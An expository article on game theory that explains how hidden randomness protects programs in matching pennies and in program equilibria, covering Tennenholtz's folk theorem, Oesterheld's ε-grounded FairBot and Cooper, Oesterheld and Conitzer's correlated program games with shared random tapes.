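# Who controls the random bits when an opponent can run your program

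## What an opponent learns by running your program, and what it can set

In some games, such as poker, a player does best to choose partly at random, because an opponent who can foresee a move can exploit it. A human player can roll a die in secret, but a computer program follows fixed instructions, so its random values must come from outside. Anyone with a copy of the program can run it beforehand as often as they like, on any values they choose. Whether randomness still protects the program depends on who produced the values used in the actual game, when they were produced, and who could read or choose them before making their own move.

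### Matching pennies

The smallest game in which this matters is matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Here one player is the owner of a program, which plays for her, and the other is her opponent. The opponent wins 1 from the owner if the sides match and loses 1 to her if they differ, so the game is zero-sum.

A player who always shows heads, or always shows tails, plays a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the two. A program that always shows tails loses every round to an opponent who has read it, and one that only leans towards tails loses more slowly. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) calculate the rate in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*. If the program shows tails with probability p, and p is above one half, an opponent who always bets on tails wins with probability p and loses with probability 1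 − p, so he gains an average of 2p − 1 a round. A program that shows tails 60% of the time therefore loses an average of 0.2 a round. If p is below one half, the opponent bets on heads and gains an average of 1 − 2p. His average gain is zero only when p is exactly one half. The game's one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, is for both players to show heads and tails with equal probability.

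In this equilibrium, randomising does not in itself raise a player's expected payoff, because every strategy earns zero on average against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that a player who feels sure the other will keep tossing coins may as well always show heads. The other can reason the same way, so both may stop randomising without any change in their expected payoffs. The reason for randomising therefore has to lie elsewhere.

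John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) founded the field, argued that a player lets chance pick his move to protect himself against an opponent who finds out how he plays. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, by the economists Reny and Robson, calls this the "concealment role of mixing" and models it by having each player assign some probability to the opponent having found out his mixed strategy. In that model, the opponent learns only the odds. If the player decides by tossing a fair coin, an opponent who finds this out knows his whole plan but can't tell how the coin will land, because the player doesn't know either.

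In *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, Koller and Pfeffer note that an optimal randomised strategy in a zero-sum game does no worse when the opponent knows it. They thought this especially valuable for game-playing programs, because opponents can sometimes get at the code and can otherwise work out the strategy by "intensive testing". This is right as long as reading and testing the program reveal only the probabilities of its moves, an assumption that can fail.

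### Code, tape, seed and draw

A program that calls a random function can show heads on one run and tails on the next with the same code, so something other than the code must make the difference. We can treat the random values as an input separate from the code, and call the sequence of them the *random tape*. The code is then a fixed rule that assigns an action to every possible tape, for instance "read one bit; show heads on 0 and tails on 1". The *live run* is the run whose output counts in the game, as opposed to somebody else's run of a copy. The *draw* is the random value in the live run, or the action it leads to. An opponent who has the code has the entire rule and lacks only the live tape.

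Most software computes its tape with a generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a short value called the *seed* into a long tape, so the same seed always gives the same tape. If the programmer writes the seed into the code, the code determines the whole tape, and the program is as deterministic as one that always shows tails, however erratic its play may look.

A deterministic program's output can look erratic, as an example in Pavlovic and colleagues shows. The natural numbers are written in binary, one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), to give a sequence that starts 011011100. In the long run, every block of bits of a given length appears as often as it would in fair coin tosses, so an opponent who only counts blocks will never find a bias to exploit. Yet a one-line loop prints the sequence, and an opponent who has read the loop wins every round. Good statistics make a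 sequence hard to tell from coin tosses for someone who has only the outputs, but they don't protect against someone who has the generator and its seed.

A seed that the owner picks afresh for each match and keeps out of the code is much better, provided it is long enough. A 16-bit seed allows only 65,536 possible tapes, and an opponent with the code can compute all of them. If one tape has to last for many rounds, each round he watches rules out roughly half of the remaining seeds. After 16 rounds, about one wrong seed remains on average; after 26, the chance that any wrong seed remains is about one in a thousand. He then knows the rest of the live tape. With a 128-bit seed the same search is hopeless, and he would need a flaw in the generator or a leak.

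The owner can also toss her coin before submission and, depending on the result, submit a program that always shows heads or one that always shows tails. Before the toss, this is the same half-and-half mixed strategy as in the previous case. But the submitted code now contains the result, so an opponent who reads or runs the program between submission and play will learn it.

### Four degrees of access

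Suppose a program reads one fair bit and shows heads or tails accordingly, and the opponent uses all the access he has before showing his own coin.

At the lowest degree of access, the opponent reads the program's probabilities and learns that heads and tails are equally likely. Whichever side he shows will therefore match half the time, so the owner's expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

Next, the opponent might run copies of the program on new tapes. The bits in the copies are independent of the live bit, so he can only estimate the probabilities. A thousand runs estimate the frequency of heads with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A million runs give a more precise estimate, but even the exact probability was no use to him when he could read it directly, so the owner still expects 0. Testing does help him against a careless program. A hundred runs have a standard error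 of about five points, which is enough in most cases to notice a 60–40 lean, and he can then collect 0.2 a round.

But if the opponent knows the live tape, he can run a copy of the program on it, see which side the copy shows, and show the same side. The owner then gets −1 every round, the same as she would get from a program that always shows heads. She also gets −1 if he sets the live tape, because he can choose a bit on which the program shows heads and then show heads himself.

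So the owner's payoff drops from 0 to −1 between the second degree and the third, and this drop depends little on how much computing the opponent has done. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) call the two cases mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only the probabilities, and pure-strategy simulation, which reveals the action that the other player will actually draw. They regard pure-strategy simulation as often unrealistic, partly because a program may have a source of randomness that the simulator cannot predict.

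The payoff can take any value between these two. An opponent who can forecast the draw correctly with probability ½ + d, where d lies between 0 and ½, shows the side he forecasts. He wins with probability ½ + d and loses with probability ½ − d, so he gains an average of 2d a round and the owner loses the same amount. She would also lose 2d a round with a hidden coin that was biased by d but could not otherwise be forecast, since 2p − 1 equals 2d when p is ½ + d.

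The formula also covers occasional leaks. If the opponent sees the live tape in a fraction q of the rounds and guesses in the others, he is right with probability q + (1 − q)/2, or ½ + q/2. The owner therefore loses q a round on average. If the source leaks in one round out of ten, she loses about 100 over a thousand rounds.

An owner who does not trust any single source can combine two. Her program reads one fair bit from each of two independent tapes and shows heads if the bits agree, tails if they differ. An opponent who knows one of the bits still faces even odds on the result, so d is zero. Setting one bit doesn't help him either, unless he can see the other bit first. Then he can choose the outcome.

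### Knowing the tape and setting it

In matching pennies, an opponent who knows the live tape does as well as one who sets it, because knowing the tape is enough to win whatever the tape is. To see the difference, we need a program that lets the opponent gain more on some tapes than on others.

Suppose a program reads one fair bit and gives its visitor a gift worth 1 if the bit is 1, and nothing if the bit is 0. A visitor who knows the live tape can predict whether he will get the gift, but he still gets it only half the time, like a visitor who knows nothing. A visitor who sets the tape writes a 1 and gets the gift every time.

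Knowing the tape helps the visitor only when he has a decision to make. Suppose a visit costs 0.6. Someone who knows only the probabilities stays away and gets 0, because he would pay 0.6 for an expected 0.5. Someone who knows the tape visits only when the bit is 1, so he gains 0.4 half the time and averages 0.2. Someone who sets the tape gains 0.4 every time.

The gap widens as the generous tapes become rarer. If the program gives the gift on one tape in a million, a visitor who only knows the live tape will almost never see a generous one. A visitor who can set the tape can run copies of the program on different tapes until one gives the gift, which takes about a million runs on average if he picks tapes at random, and then use that tape in the live run. For an owner whose program misbehaves only on very rare tapes, the ability to set the tape is the access to worry about, because it lets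 a visitor trigger the fault every time.

A simulator is anyone who runs or otherwise predicts another player's program. He can always supply bits to a copy, because the copy is on his machine. He then sees what the program does on those bits, but this helps him predict the actual draw only if the live run reads the same ones. That can happen if he learns the live bits and gives them to the copy, or if he chooses bits for the copy and then forces them on the live run. Otherwise he learns only the program's rule and its odds, which give him no advantage in matching pennies against a player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

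### When all the players are programs

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other players' programs as input and then outputs an action. Since the rules reveal the code, only the random bits each program uses can stay hidden. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player gains by changing only their own.

Results about these games use the *minimax value*, the most a player can secure when all the others try to minimize her payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, Koller and Pfeffer describe it as the best worst-case payoff. For the owner in matching pennies it is 0, which depends on both players' coins staying hidden. If she had to show her side first, she could secure only −1, and if she could see the opponent's side before choosing, she would get +1. With three or more players, the value can also depend on whether a player's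 opponents toss their coins separately or share one.

A *folk theorem* is a result that every achievable combination of payoffs giving each player at least her minimax value (in some versions, more than it) occurs in some equilibrium. The name comes from repeated games, where the result circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. The players sustain such an equilibrium by threatening to hold anyone who departs from the agreed behaviour to her minimax value, so no player gains by departing.

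A program may need random bits to carry out its threat, and then it matters who can see them. In matching pennies with a third action, "deal", each player gets 0.5 if both choose it. If only one does, that player loses 1 and the other wins 1. Without programs the deal fails, because either player can get 1 instead of 0.5 by switching to heads or tails. With programs, both players can submit one that plays "deal" when the other program has the same text as itself, and otherwise uses a fair random bit to choose heads or tails. A player who submits something else can then expect 0 at best, so the deal holds. But if her program can run the other one on the same random bits it will use in the game, she can predict its choice and win 1, so she does better by breaking the deal than by accepting 0.5.

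## Program equilibrium: coins tossed after the programs report, and coins tossed inside them

The deal in matching pennies holds only if the player who breaks it can't predict the other program's coin. One way to ensure this is to have each program output probabilities and toss the coins only after both programs have finished, when neither can react to the result. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which gave the concept its name, uses this model.

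### Programs that compare their texts

Von Neumann pointed out that a computer can treat a program both as instructions to carry out and as a file to read. Tennenholtz applied this idea to games, where it lets two programs read each other before either acts.

His first example is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version with simple numbers, each of two players either defects, taking 1 for herself, or cooperates, giving the other player 3. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so without programs both defect.

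In Tennenholtz's language, a program ends with a command DO(x, y), which means "cooperate with probability x and defect with probability y". Suppose both players submit the same program, which outputs DO(1, 0) if the two programs have the same text and DO(0, 1) otherwise. Both then cooperate. If a player submits anything else, her opponent's program defects and she gets at most 1, so neither player wants to change her program. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the economists McAfee and Howard had found the same trick in the 1980s.

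That example needs no coins, because all the probabilities are 0 or 1. Tennenholtz's general result, a folk theorem for any number of players, does use them. The players first fix a target, a mixed strategy for each of them. The target must give each player an expected payoff of at least her minimax value, calculated assuming that her opponents toss their coins separately. The players then all submit the same text, which contains a table of mixed strategies. For each player, the table lists her target strategy and the strategies the others can use to hold her to her minimax value.

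When the program runs, it compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it outputs its owner's part in the target. If some player's text differs, it outputs its owner's part in punishing that player. These programs form an equilibrium because a player who changes her program alone gets at most her minimax value, and the target gives her at least that much.

The theorem also guarantees every player at least her minimax value in any program equilibrium. With two players, this follows from the late coin toss. A player can submit a program that ignores the other program and outputs the mixed strategy that secures her minimax value. The other program can read this strategy but can't use it to push her below that value, because nobody has tossed the coin yet.

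### Punishing with a coin that nobody has tossed yet

In matching pennies with the extra "deal" action, the punishing program outputs probability ½ for heads, ½ for tails and 0 for "deal". The deviator's program gets these same three numbers however many times it runs the punishing program. She can't exploit them, so the deal holds.

A program that tossed the coin itself would lose this protection if the deviator could rerun it on the same random bits. A fixed punishment would be no better, since she could read that too. No agreement could hold in this game if each player could be sure of getting 1 by breaking it, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 1, which is their total under the deal.

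The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem because its punishment is defection, which works equally well when the opponent can predict it. The coins used in the agreed play don't need to be hidden either. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview of February 2026, Oesterheld gave Filan an example in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always does. With the payoffs above, they average 3.4 and 1.8, both better than the 1 they'd get from mutual defection. The second player might want to find out when the first is about to defect, and defect as well. But a program that did this would have a different text, so the first player's program would always defect against it. In Tennenholtz's construction, then, only the coins used for punishment have to stay unknown.

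Someone has to toss the coins honestly after the programs report, because a player who tossed her own coin in private could report whatever result suited her. Tennenholtz assumes that the players' strategies take effect in parallel once the programs have finished, and he notes that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out the strategies.

Two smaller limits follow from the output being a list of probabilities. The first is precision, since a machine that stores k binary digits can state a probability only to within 2⁻ᵏ, as Tennenholtz points out in a footnote. In rock-paper-scissors the safe strategy plays each action one third of the time, and with eight digits a program can come no closer than 85, 85 and 86 parts in 256. An opponent who reads the program can gain 1/256 a round on average by always playing the action that beats the most likely one. With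 32 digits, the gain would be less than a billionth.

The second limit is that the players toss separate coins. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two places. At one place the first friend gets 2 and the second gets 1, at the other these payoffs are swapped, and both get 0 if they miss each other. If a single fair coin picked the place, each would average 1.5. If each tossed a fair coin, they would miss each other half the time and average 0.75, and separate biased coins can't give both of them 1.5 either. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore covers only payoffs that the players can reach with separate coins.

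The coin can also be tossed inside the program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates the theorem for programs that output an action and read their random values from a tape. Each program has its own tape, and the other programs receive its source code but not its tape. The same payoffs are possible as before. A coin tossed inside the program protects its owner as well as a later toss does, so long as no other program can access the tape of the live run.

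### A program that runs its opponent

Comparing texts fails to recognize programs that do the same thing but are written differently. If one programmer writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate", the two programs defect against each other. An extra space would have the same effect. To cooperate, the players would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, judged such an equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice, and he looked for a program that responds to what the other one does.

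The obvious candidate runs the other program and copies its action. This works if only one player uses such a program. If both do, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever outputs anything. Oesterheld solved this by adding a coin toss. His ε-grounded FairBot (FairBot from here on) cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program, with FairBot as that program's opponent, and copies its action.

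Every run tosses new coins. In the Python version in the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, the program's first line generates a new random number, and the nested runs execute this line too. When two FairBots meet, each live run therefore starts a chain of runs, each of which stops the chain with probability ε. The chain contains at least n nested runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. Summing these probabilities over n = 1, 2, 3, … gives the average number of nested runs, (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1.

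The last run in the chain cooperates, the run above it copies that action, and so on up to the live run. Both players therefore cooperate every time, and the coin tosses affect only how long this takes. This works even if one of the two programs has ε set to 0, because the other will eventually stop the chain.

Filan objected that this back and forth looked wasteful. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a clever compiler could recognise two FairBots and draw the length of the chain directly, without running anything. For two FairBots it wouldn't need the length, since copying a cooperative move any number of times gives a cooperative move.

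### How large ε can be

A bigger ε makes the programs faster, but it also gives a larger payoff to a program that always defects. To find the limit on ε, suppose cooperating gives the other player b and defecting gives oneself c, where b is larger than c. In the example, b is 3 and c is 1. The derivation below is ours, and its result for this example matches Oesterheld's.

Suppose that FairBot meets a program that cooperates against it with probability q. A nested run of this program receives the same input as its live run, namely FairBot's source code, and it tosses new coins. It too cooperates with probability q. FairBot cooperates either because its own coin tells it to or because it copies a cooperative run, so it does so with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The other program's owner can then expect

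b[ε + (1 − ε)q] + c(1 − q) = bε + c + q[(1 − ε)b − c].

If the last bracket is positive, her best choice is q = 1, which means always cooperating. If it is zero, every q gives her the same payoff. If it is negative, her best choice is to always defect. So cooperation is a best response as long as (1 − ε)b ≥ c, which is equivalent to ε ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit on ε is 2/3 and the expected payoff is 1 + 3ε + q(2 − 3ε). Oesterheld gives the same limit for two FairBots with these payoffs, even when their values of ε differ. The table shows the payoff to the other program's owner for three ways of playing against FairBot. It also shows how many nested runs each live run needs when two FairBots with the same ε meet.

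| ε | Always defect | Cooperate half the time | Always cooperate | Average nested runs, two FairBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 2.015 | 3 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.15 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.25 |

An ε near 0.1 looks like a sensible compromise. FairBot then gets 0.9 on average against a program that always defects, where plain defection would have earned it 1. Much smaller values add a lot of running time. With ε at 0.01, a live run has a 60% chance of needing at least 50 nested runs, while with ε at 0.1 the chance is about half a percent. Filan mentions a tournament that disqualified programs for running too long. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a related problem, a program that copies its opponent but defects if the simulation takes more than a second, so it will defect against a slow FairBot.

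Oesterheld extended the idea to other two-player games. The program plays some opening action with probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and responds to its action. He compares FairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the game is played once, and the earlier rounds are nested runs of the programs.

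We can also use the extension to check whether the coin inside such a program can support a mixed punishment. In matching pennies with the deal, suppose the program plays "deal" with probability ε and otherwise runs the other program. If the other program plays "deal" in that run, the first program does too, and if not, it tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails. By our calculation, a player who always breaks the deal against this program wins 1 with probability ε and averages 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is ε. Breaking the deal only some of the time gives her less than the better of always breaking it and always keeping it. The deal therefore holds as long as ε is at most 0.5 and she can't read the live tape.

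### What a nested run reveals

FairBot copies what the other program did in a simulation. Oesterheld's abstract describes this as acting "as the opponent acts", which is exact only if the opponent acts the same way on every random tape. Otherwise FairBot copies one sample of the opponent's play, and the opponent may act differently in the live run.

Take a program that ignores its opponent and cooperates half the time, on the toss of a coin. FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)/2, or ½ + ε/2. This is independent of what the other program does in the live run, because the nested run used other coins. So FairBot cooperates while the other defects in ½ × (½ + ε/2), or ¼ + ε/4, of all plays. With ε at 0.1, that is 27.5%. In another 22.5% FairBot defects while the other cooperates. The two actions agree exactly half the time, as they would if FairBot had never looked. (These figures,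 too, are our own.)

If FairBot could run the other program on its live tape, it would copy the action that program actually takes, except when its own coin made it cooperate. The two actions would then differ only when the coin made FairBot cooperate and the other program defected, which happens in 5% of plays. Neither player's average payoff would change, because FairBot would still cooperate 55% of the time and the other program 50%. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player's payoff is what she receives from the other player plus what she takes herself, so the averages don't depend on how often both programs defect in the same play. In matching pennies, the averages do depend on how often the two actions match.

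So in the prisoner's dilemma FairBot can do without the draw, provided that the sample is fair. The sample may be unfair if the other player knows in advance which tape her program will read in the live run. She can write a program that defects if its tape begins with the bits she expects and cooperates otherwise. FairBot runs this program on a new tape, where it almost certainly cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too. In the live run, her program reads the expected bits and defects, so she gets 4 and FairBot's owner gets 0.

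When ε is 0.1, she needs to know only two bits of the live tape to gain from this attack. A program that looks for one known bit defects in half of FairBot's simulations and earns her 2.65, less than the 3 she'd get for cooperating. With two known bits, it defects in only a quarter of them and earns her 3.325. The attack works however unpredictable FairBot's own coins are. The equilibrium requires that the other player can't know the live tape when she writes her program, and that programs can't tell a live run from a nested one in some other way, such as by checking a clock.

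### Proofs that cover every tape

A program can learn about the draw without seeing the live tape if the other program would do the same thing on every tape. Some programs for the prisoner's dilemma look for a mathematical proof that if they cooperate, their opponent will too. They cooperate if they find one and defect otherwise. Oesterheld showed that such programs and FairBot cooperate with each other.

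To do this he had to define what it means to prove something about a program that tosses coins. He gives FairBot an infinite random tape. If ε is 1/8, for example, FairBot cooperates when the first three bits are all 0 and otherwise runs its opponent. The proof then needs only two cases. On a tape that starts with three zeros, FairBot cooperates. On any other tape it does what its opponent does, so it cooperates if the opponent does. The conclusion covers every tape, including the one used in the actual game, whereas a simulation covers only the tape it used. No such proof exists for a program that cooperates half the time, so the proof-seeking program defects against it.

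The size of ε matters again in one of Oesterheld's cases. PrudentBot is designed to exploit opponents that cooperate unconditionally. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect, with at least some set probability, against a program that always defects. FairBot defects against such a program with probability 1 − ε. If the required probability is 95% and ε is 0.1, FairBot fails the test because it defects with probability only 90%. PrudentBot then defects, and FairBot does the same except when its own coin makes it cooperate. If ε were 0.05 or less, both programs would cooperate.

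### Tossing the coin before submission

A player can also randomize before the programs run. Oesterheld described to Filan a scheme in which the player picks a program at random from a list, and the programs themselves contain no coins. The first program on the list always cooperates. The second cooperates if the other player's program cooperates against the first, the third cooperates if that program cooperates against the second, and so on.

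The other player's program reads the one she submits, so it knows the result of her toss. It could defect against the first program and be sure of 4, but the second program checks whether it would do this, and defects if so. Suppose, to use our own numbers, that she picks the first program with probability 0.1, the second with probability 0.09, the third with 0.081, and so on, each 0.9 times as likely as the one before. Defecting against the first program gains the other player 1 in 10% of plays but loses 3 in the 9% of plays in which she submits the second, for an average loss of 0.17. The same comparison holds at every step of the list. If each program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it, defecting brings no gain as long as ε is at most 1 − c/b, the limit we found for FairBot.

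In matching pennies, a coin tossed before submission was no use to its owner once her opponent could read the code. Here the toss works even though the other program can read the result, because how that program acts after one result determines its payoff after another.

Oesterheld brought this scheme up when Filan complained that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could have got 4 by defecting. A program that looks easy to exploit may be one item on such a list, so it isn't obvious that FairBot should exploit it, though it probably should in a tournament full of hastily written programs.

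### When several runs need the same tape

FairBot runs one other program at a time, which is enough for copying a single opponent. With three players, a program would run both of the others before choosing an action. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that the runs then multiply. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than 1 whenever ε is below one half. A run stops at once with probability ε, and otherwise it finishes only if both of the runs it starts finish, so the chance s that a run finishes satisfies s = ε + (1 − ε)s². For ε below one half, the relevant solution is s = ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.1, a run finishes only one time in nine.

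Each of these runs tosses its own coin, and a single branch that keeps going is enough to delay the rest. It would help if they all stopped at the same point, but they would have to read the same random values to do so. Oesterheld explained to Filan that this requires programs that take a tape of random values as an input, rather than calling a random function whenever they need a number. A program that runs another can then choose which tape to give it.

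Passing on the whole tape unchanged doesn't work, however, even with just two FairBots. Suppose that both live runs read the same tape and that ε is 1/8. If the first three bits are all 0, both programs cooperate at once. Otherwise, the first program runs the second on the same tape, the second reads the same three bits and runs the first, and so on forever. New coins gave each run another chance to stop, but here the whole chain has only one chance. By our calculation, the programs therefore halt with probability ε, which is 1/8. If each live run had its own tape and passed that on unchanged, both would halt with probability only 1/64.

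Oesterheld allows the game's rules to count a program that never halts as defecting. Under that rule, two FairBots with one unchanged tape would average 1.25 each, instead of the 3 they would get with new coins. A programmer can accidentally cause the same problem by resetting the random generator to a fixed seed on the program's first line. Every run then starts with the same random number, so the program either always cooperates at once or, against a copy of itself, never finishes.

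The remedy that Cooper and colleagues found is to remove at least the first value from the tape before passing it on.

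## A shared random sequence that each program passes to the programs it runs

A program can shorten another program's tape only if the rules let it supply that tape. Cooper and colleagues define a game that allows this, which they call the correlated program game. Every program in it is deterministic and takes three inputs: the source code of the other players' programs, a shared tape and a private tape. Each tape is an endless list of independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the live runs, all the programs read the same shared tape, and each reads its own private tape.

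A program that runs a copy of another program can pass it the whole shared tape, the shared tape with entries cut off the front, or a made-up tape. It can't pass on the other program's live private tape, because it never receives that tape. Running a program that doesn't use its private bits on the live shared tape reveals the action it will actually take, so the shared tape allows pure-strategy simulation of such programs. Other programs can learn only the probability of each action when a program uses its private bits.

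### Counting up to the first low value

The program that Cooper and colleagues propose has a small threshold ε, like FairBot, and works for any number of players:

1. Read the shared tape up to the first value below ε, and count the values before it. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, take an opening action.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including this one, on the shared tape with its first T entries removed, and record the actions. Do the same with T − 1 entries removed, then T − 2, and so on down to one.
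4. Apply a fixed rule, called the policy, to the recorded actions to choose an action.

Suppose two such programs play the prisoner's dilemma with ε at 0.2, and the shared tape starts 0.7, 0.5, 0.1. Both programs' policy is to cooperate unless the record contains a defection. The third value is the first below 0.2, so T is 2. Each live run therefore carries out the runs in the first two rows of the table before it acts.

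| Run | Start of its tape | Its own T | Record it builds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two entries removed | 0.1 | 0 | empty | cooperate |
| One entry removed | 0.5, 0.1 | 1 | one step | cooperate |
| Live | 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 2 | two steps | cooperate |

The runs in the middle row have to build their own record, so they run both programs again on the tape that starts with 0.1. If one program always defected when its T was 1, the defection would appear in the second step of the live record, and the other program would defect in the live run. The record resembles the history of a repeated game in which the live run is the last round.

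### Why the runs come to an end

When a three-player FairBot runs both opponents with new random bits, the runs may never end. Cooper and colleagues prove that changing the number of simulations doesn't fix this if each run still starts more than one new run on average.

With the shortened tape, the number of branches no longer matters. Every nested run has a smaller T than the run that started it, so every branch reaches the low value after at most T levels. The tape contains a low value with probability 1, and when ε is 0.2, an average of four values come before the first one.

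The programs needn't have the same ε, because none of them cuts the tape past the first value that is low enough for all of them. Suppose one program's ε is 0.2 and the other's is 0.6, and the tape is the same as before. The program with 0.6 stops counting at 0.5, so its T is 1 and it runs both programs on the tape that starts with 0.5. On that tape, the program with 0.2 has a T of 1, so it runs both on the tape that starts with 0.1, where both stop.

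Cooper and colleagues show that if a player submits some other kind of program, the programs still halt as long as this one meets a few conditions. It may pass the tape on whole or remove up to some fixed number of entries, but it must not run itself in the same match, and it can start only finitely many runs directly. If it removes up to c entries at a time, it might skip a single low value, but it can't skip c + 1 low values in a row, and such a block eventually turns up. The conditions also rule out specially made tapes that would have no chance of arising at random, such as one on which every value is 0.9, which would keep a copy counting forever.

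Nothing in a nested run's tape shows that it has been shortened, because the remaining values are independent of those removed. A tape that starts 0.5, 0.1 could equally well belong to a live run. Whatever T a program counts, the live run stops at that step with probability ε, given that it gets that far. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for defecting alone. A defector therefore gains 1 if she has picked the live step. Otherwise the other program defects in the live run and she loses 2. With ε at 0.2, she loses 1.4 on average. Cooperation holds for ε up to 2/3, the same limit as for FairBot.

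The runs end with probability 1, but they can take a very long time. By our count, with n players who all use the same ε, one live run leads to (n + 1)ᵀ − 1 nested runs. With three players and a T of 10, that is 1,048,575. When ε is 0.2, T is at least 10 in 11% of cases. Each increase of 1 in T multiplies the number of runs by about 4 but is only 0.8 times as likely, so the average is infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average is infinite whenever at least two of the programs have an ε below one half.

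Nearly all this work is repetition. Each shortened tape has only n different programs to run, so three players with a T of 10 require only 30 different runs. If the computer stores each result and reuses it, the expected running time becomes finite. If the policies themselves also run in polynomial time, the expected running time grows no faster than a power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value among the programs.

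### Finding out who defected first

A program could avoid the branching by running only one opponent, chosen at random, and in some games this is enough. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma described by Cooper and colleagues, each cooperator gives everyone 1, while a defector takes 2 for herself. Programs that copy one randomly chosen player can keep everyone cooperating if ε is at most 1/3. This works because defecting punishes all the other players at once, including whoever defected first.

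It does matter in another of their games, whose players we can describe as two workers and a referee. Each worker can cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives her 8 and the others nothing. The referee can take 3 from one worker and give it to the other, or leave them alone. If both workers cooperate and the referee leaves them alone, everyone gets 6.

A worker who defects alone gains 5. If the other worker defects in response, the first worker loses 3 of this and keeps 2, unless the referee also fines her. But if the referee's program runs only one worker's program and the result is a defection, that result doesn't show whether the worker started it or was responding to the other. If the referee fines the worker who was responding, the one who started it keeps the 2.

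With the shared tape, the referee's program has both workers' actions at every step, in order, and can fine whoever defected first. A worker who starts defecting at a given step gains 5 if the live run is at that step and loses 1 if the live run comes later. The deal holds if 5ε is at most 1 − ε, so ε can be at most 1/6. The 0.2 in the table above would be slightly too large for this game.

### Keeping private bits out of the record

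A program needs to give each copy it runs a private tape as well as a shared one, and the only live private tape it has is its own. Suppose two programs each choose heads or tails by their first private bit. In the live runs, their choices match half the time. If a third program ran both and gave them the same private tape, their choices would match every time. Cooper and colleagues don't simply let programs record what the others do with their private bits, because the copies' actions would be correlated in a way that the live actions are not.

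Instead, they use an operation called apply*, which runs a program and returns its action if the program has not read the private tape. If the program has read any of the tape, apply* hides the action and returns a marker with that player's number. Passing the private tape to another apply* run doesn't count as reading it.

Apply* checks whether a program reads its private bits, so a program that reads one bit and ignores it still produces the marker. Checking whether the bits affect the action would be more accurate, but no procedure can do this for every program.

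Since nothing in the record depends on private bits, all live programs that count the same T get the same record, so they agree on who deviated and when. A policy can also treat the marker itself as an offence, so a player can't disguise an occasional defection as private randomising. A program can use private bits for a punishment without spoiling the rest of the record, which lets the players return to cooperation later.

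In matching pennies with the deal, the coin used for punishment must come from the private tape, because the deviator's program can read the shared one. By our calculation, a player who breaks the deal at every step then expects ε, the same as against the two-player program in the previous section, so the deal again holds for ε up to one half.

### Which payoffs are possible

Cooper and colleagues use these programs to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. They show that if all but one of the players use such programs with the same ε, and the remaining player submits almost any program that halts against them, the expected payoffs match those of a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. Results about repeated games then carry over, so any achievable payoffs that give every player more than her minimax value occur in some equilibrium if ε is small enough.

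Tennenholtz's theorem also covers payoffs exactly equal to the minimax value, but these programs need payoffs that exceed it by some margin. A deviator's first deviation goes unpunished whenever the live run falls on that step, so the punishment has to reduce her payoff enough to offset what she gains from it.

The shared tape allows payoffs that separate coins can't reach. In the example of the two friends, both programs can go to one place when T is even and to the other when T is odd. The friends always meet, because their programs read the same T. With ε at 0.1, T is even 52.6% of the time, so the friends average about 1.53 and 1.47. A smaller ε brings both averages closer to 1.5, which separate coins couldn't give both of them. The general proof similarly fixes a sequence of actions in advance and uses T to select which of them the players take in the live run. It chooses the sequence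 so that the average payoffs exactly equal the target payoffs.

The minimax values in the theorem assume that the punishing players randomize independently. With three or more players, the punishers might hold a deviator to a lower payoff if they shared random bits that she couldn't see. The shared tape can't provide such bits because her program reads it too.

### Where the shared tape comes from

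Every program may read the shared tape during the game, but, as with FairBot, no player may know the live tape when she writes her program. She could exploit that knowledge even if she knew only T, the position of the first low value. If she knows that the live T will be 7, she can submit a program that defects when T is 7 and cooperates at every earlier step.

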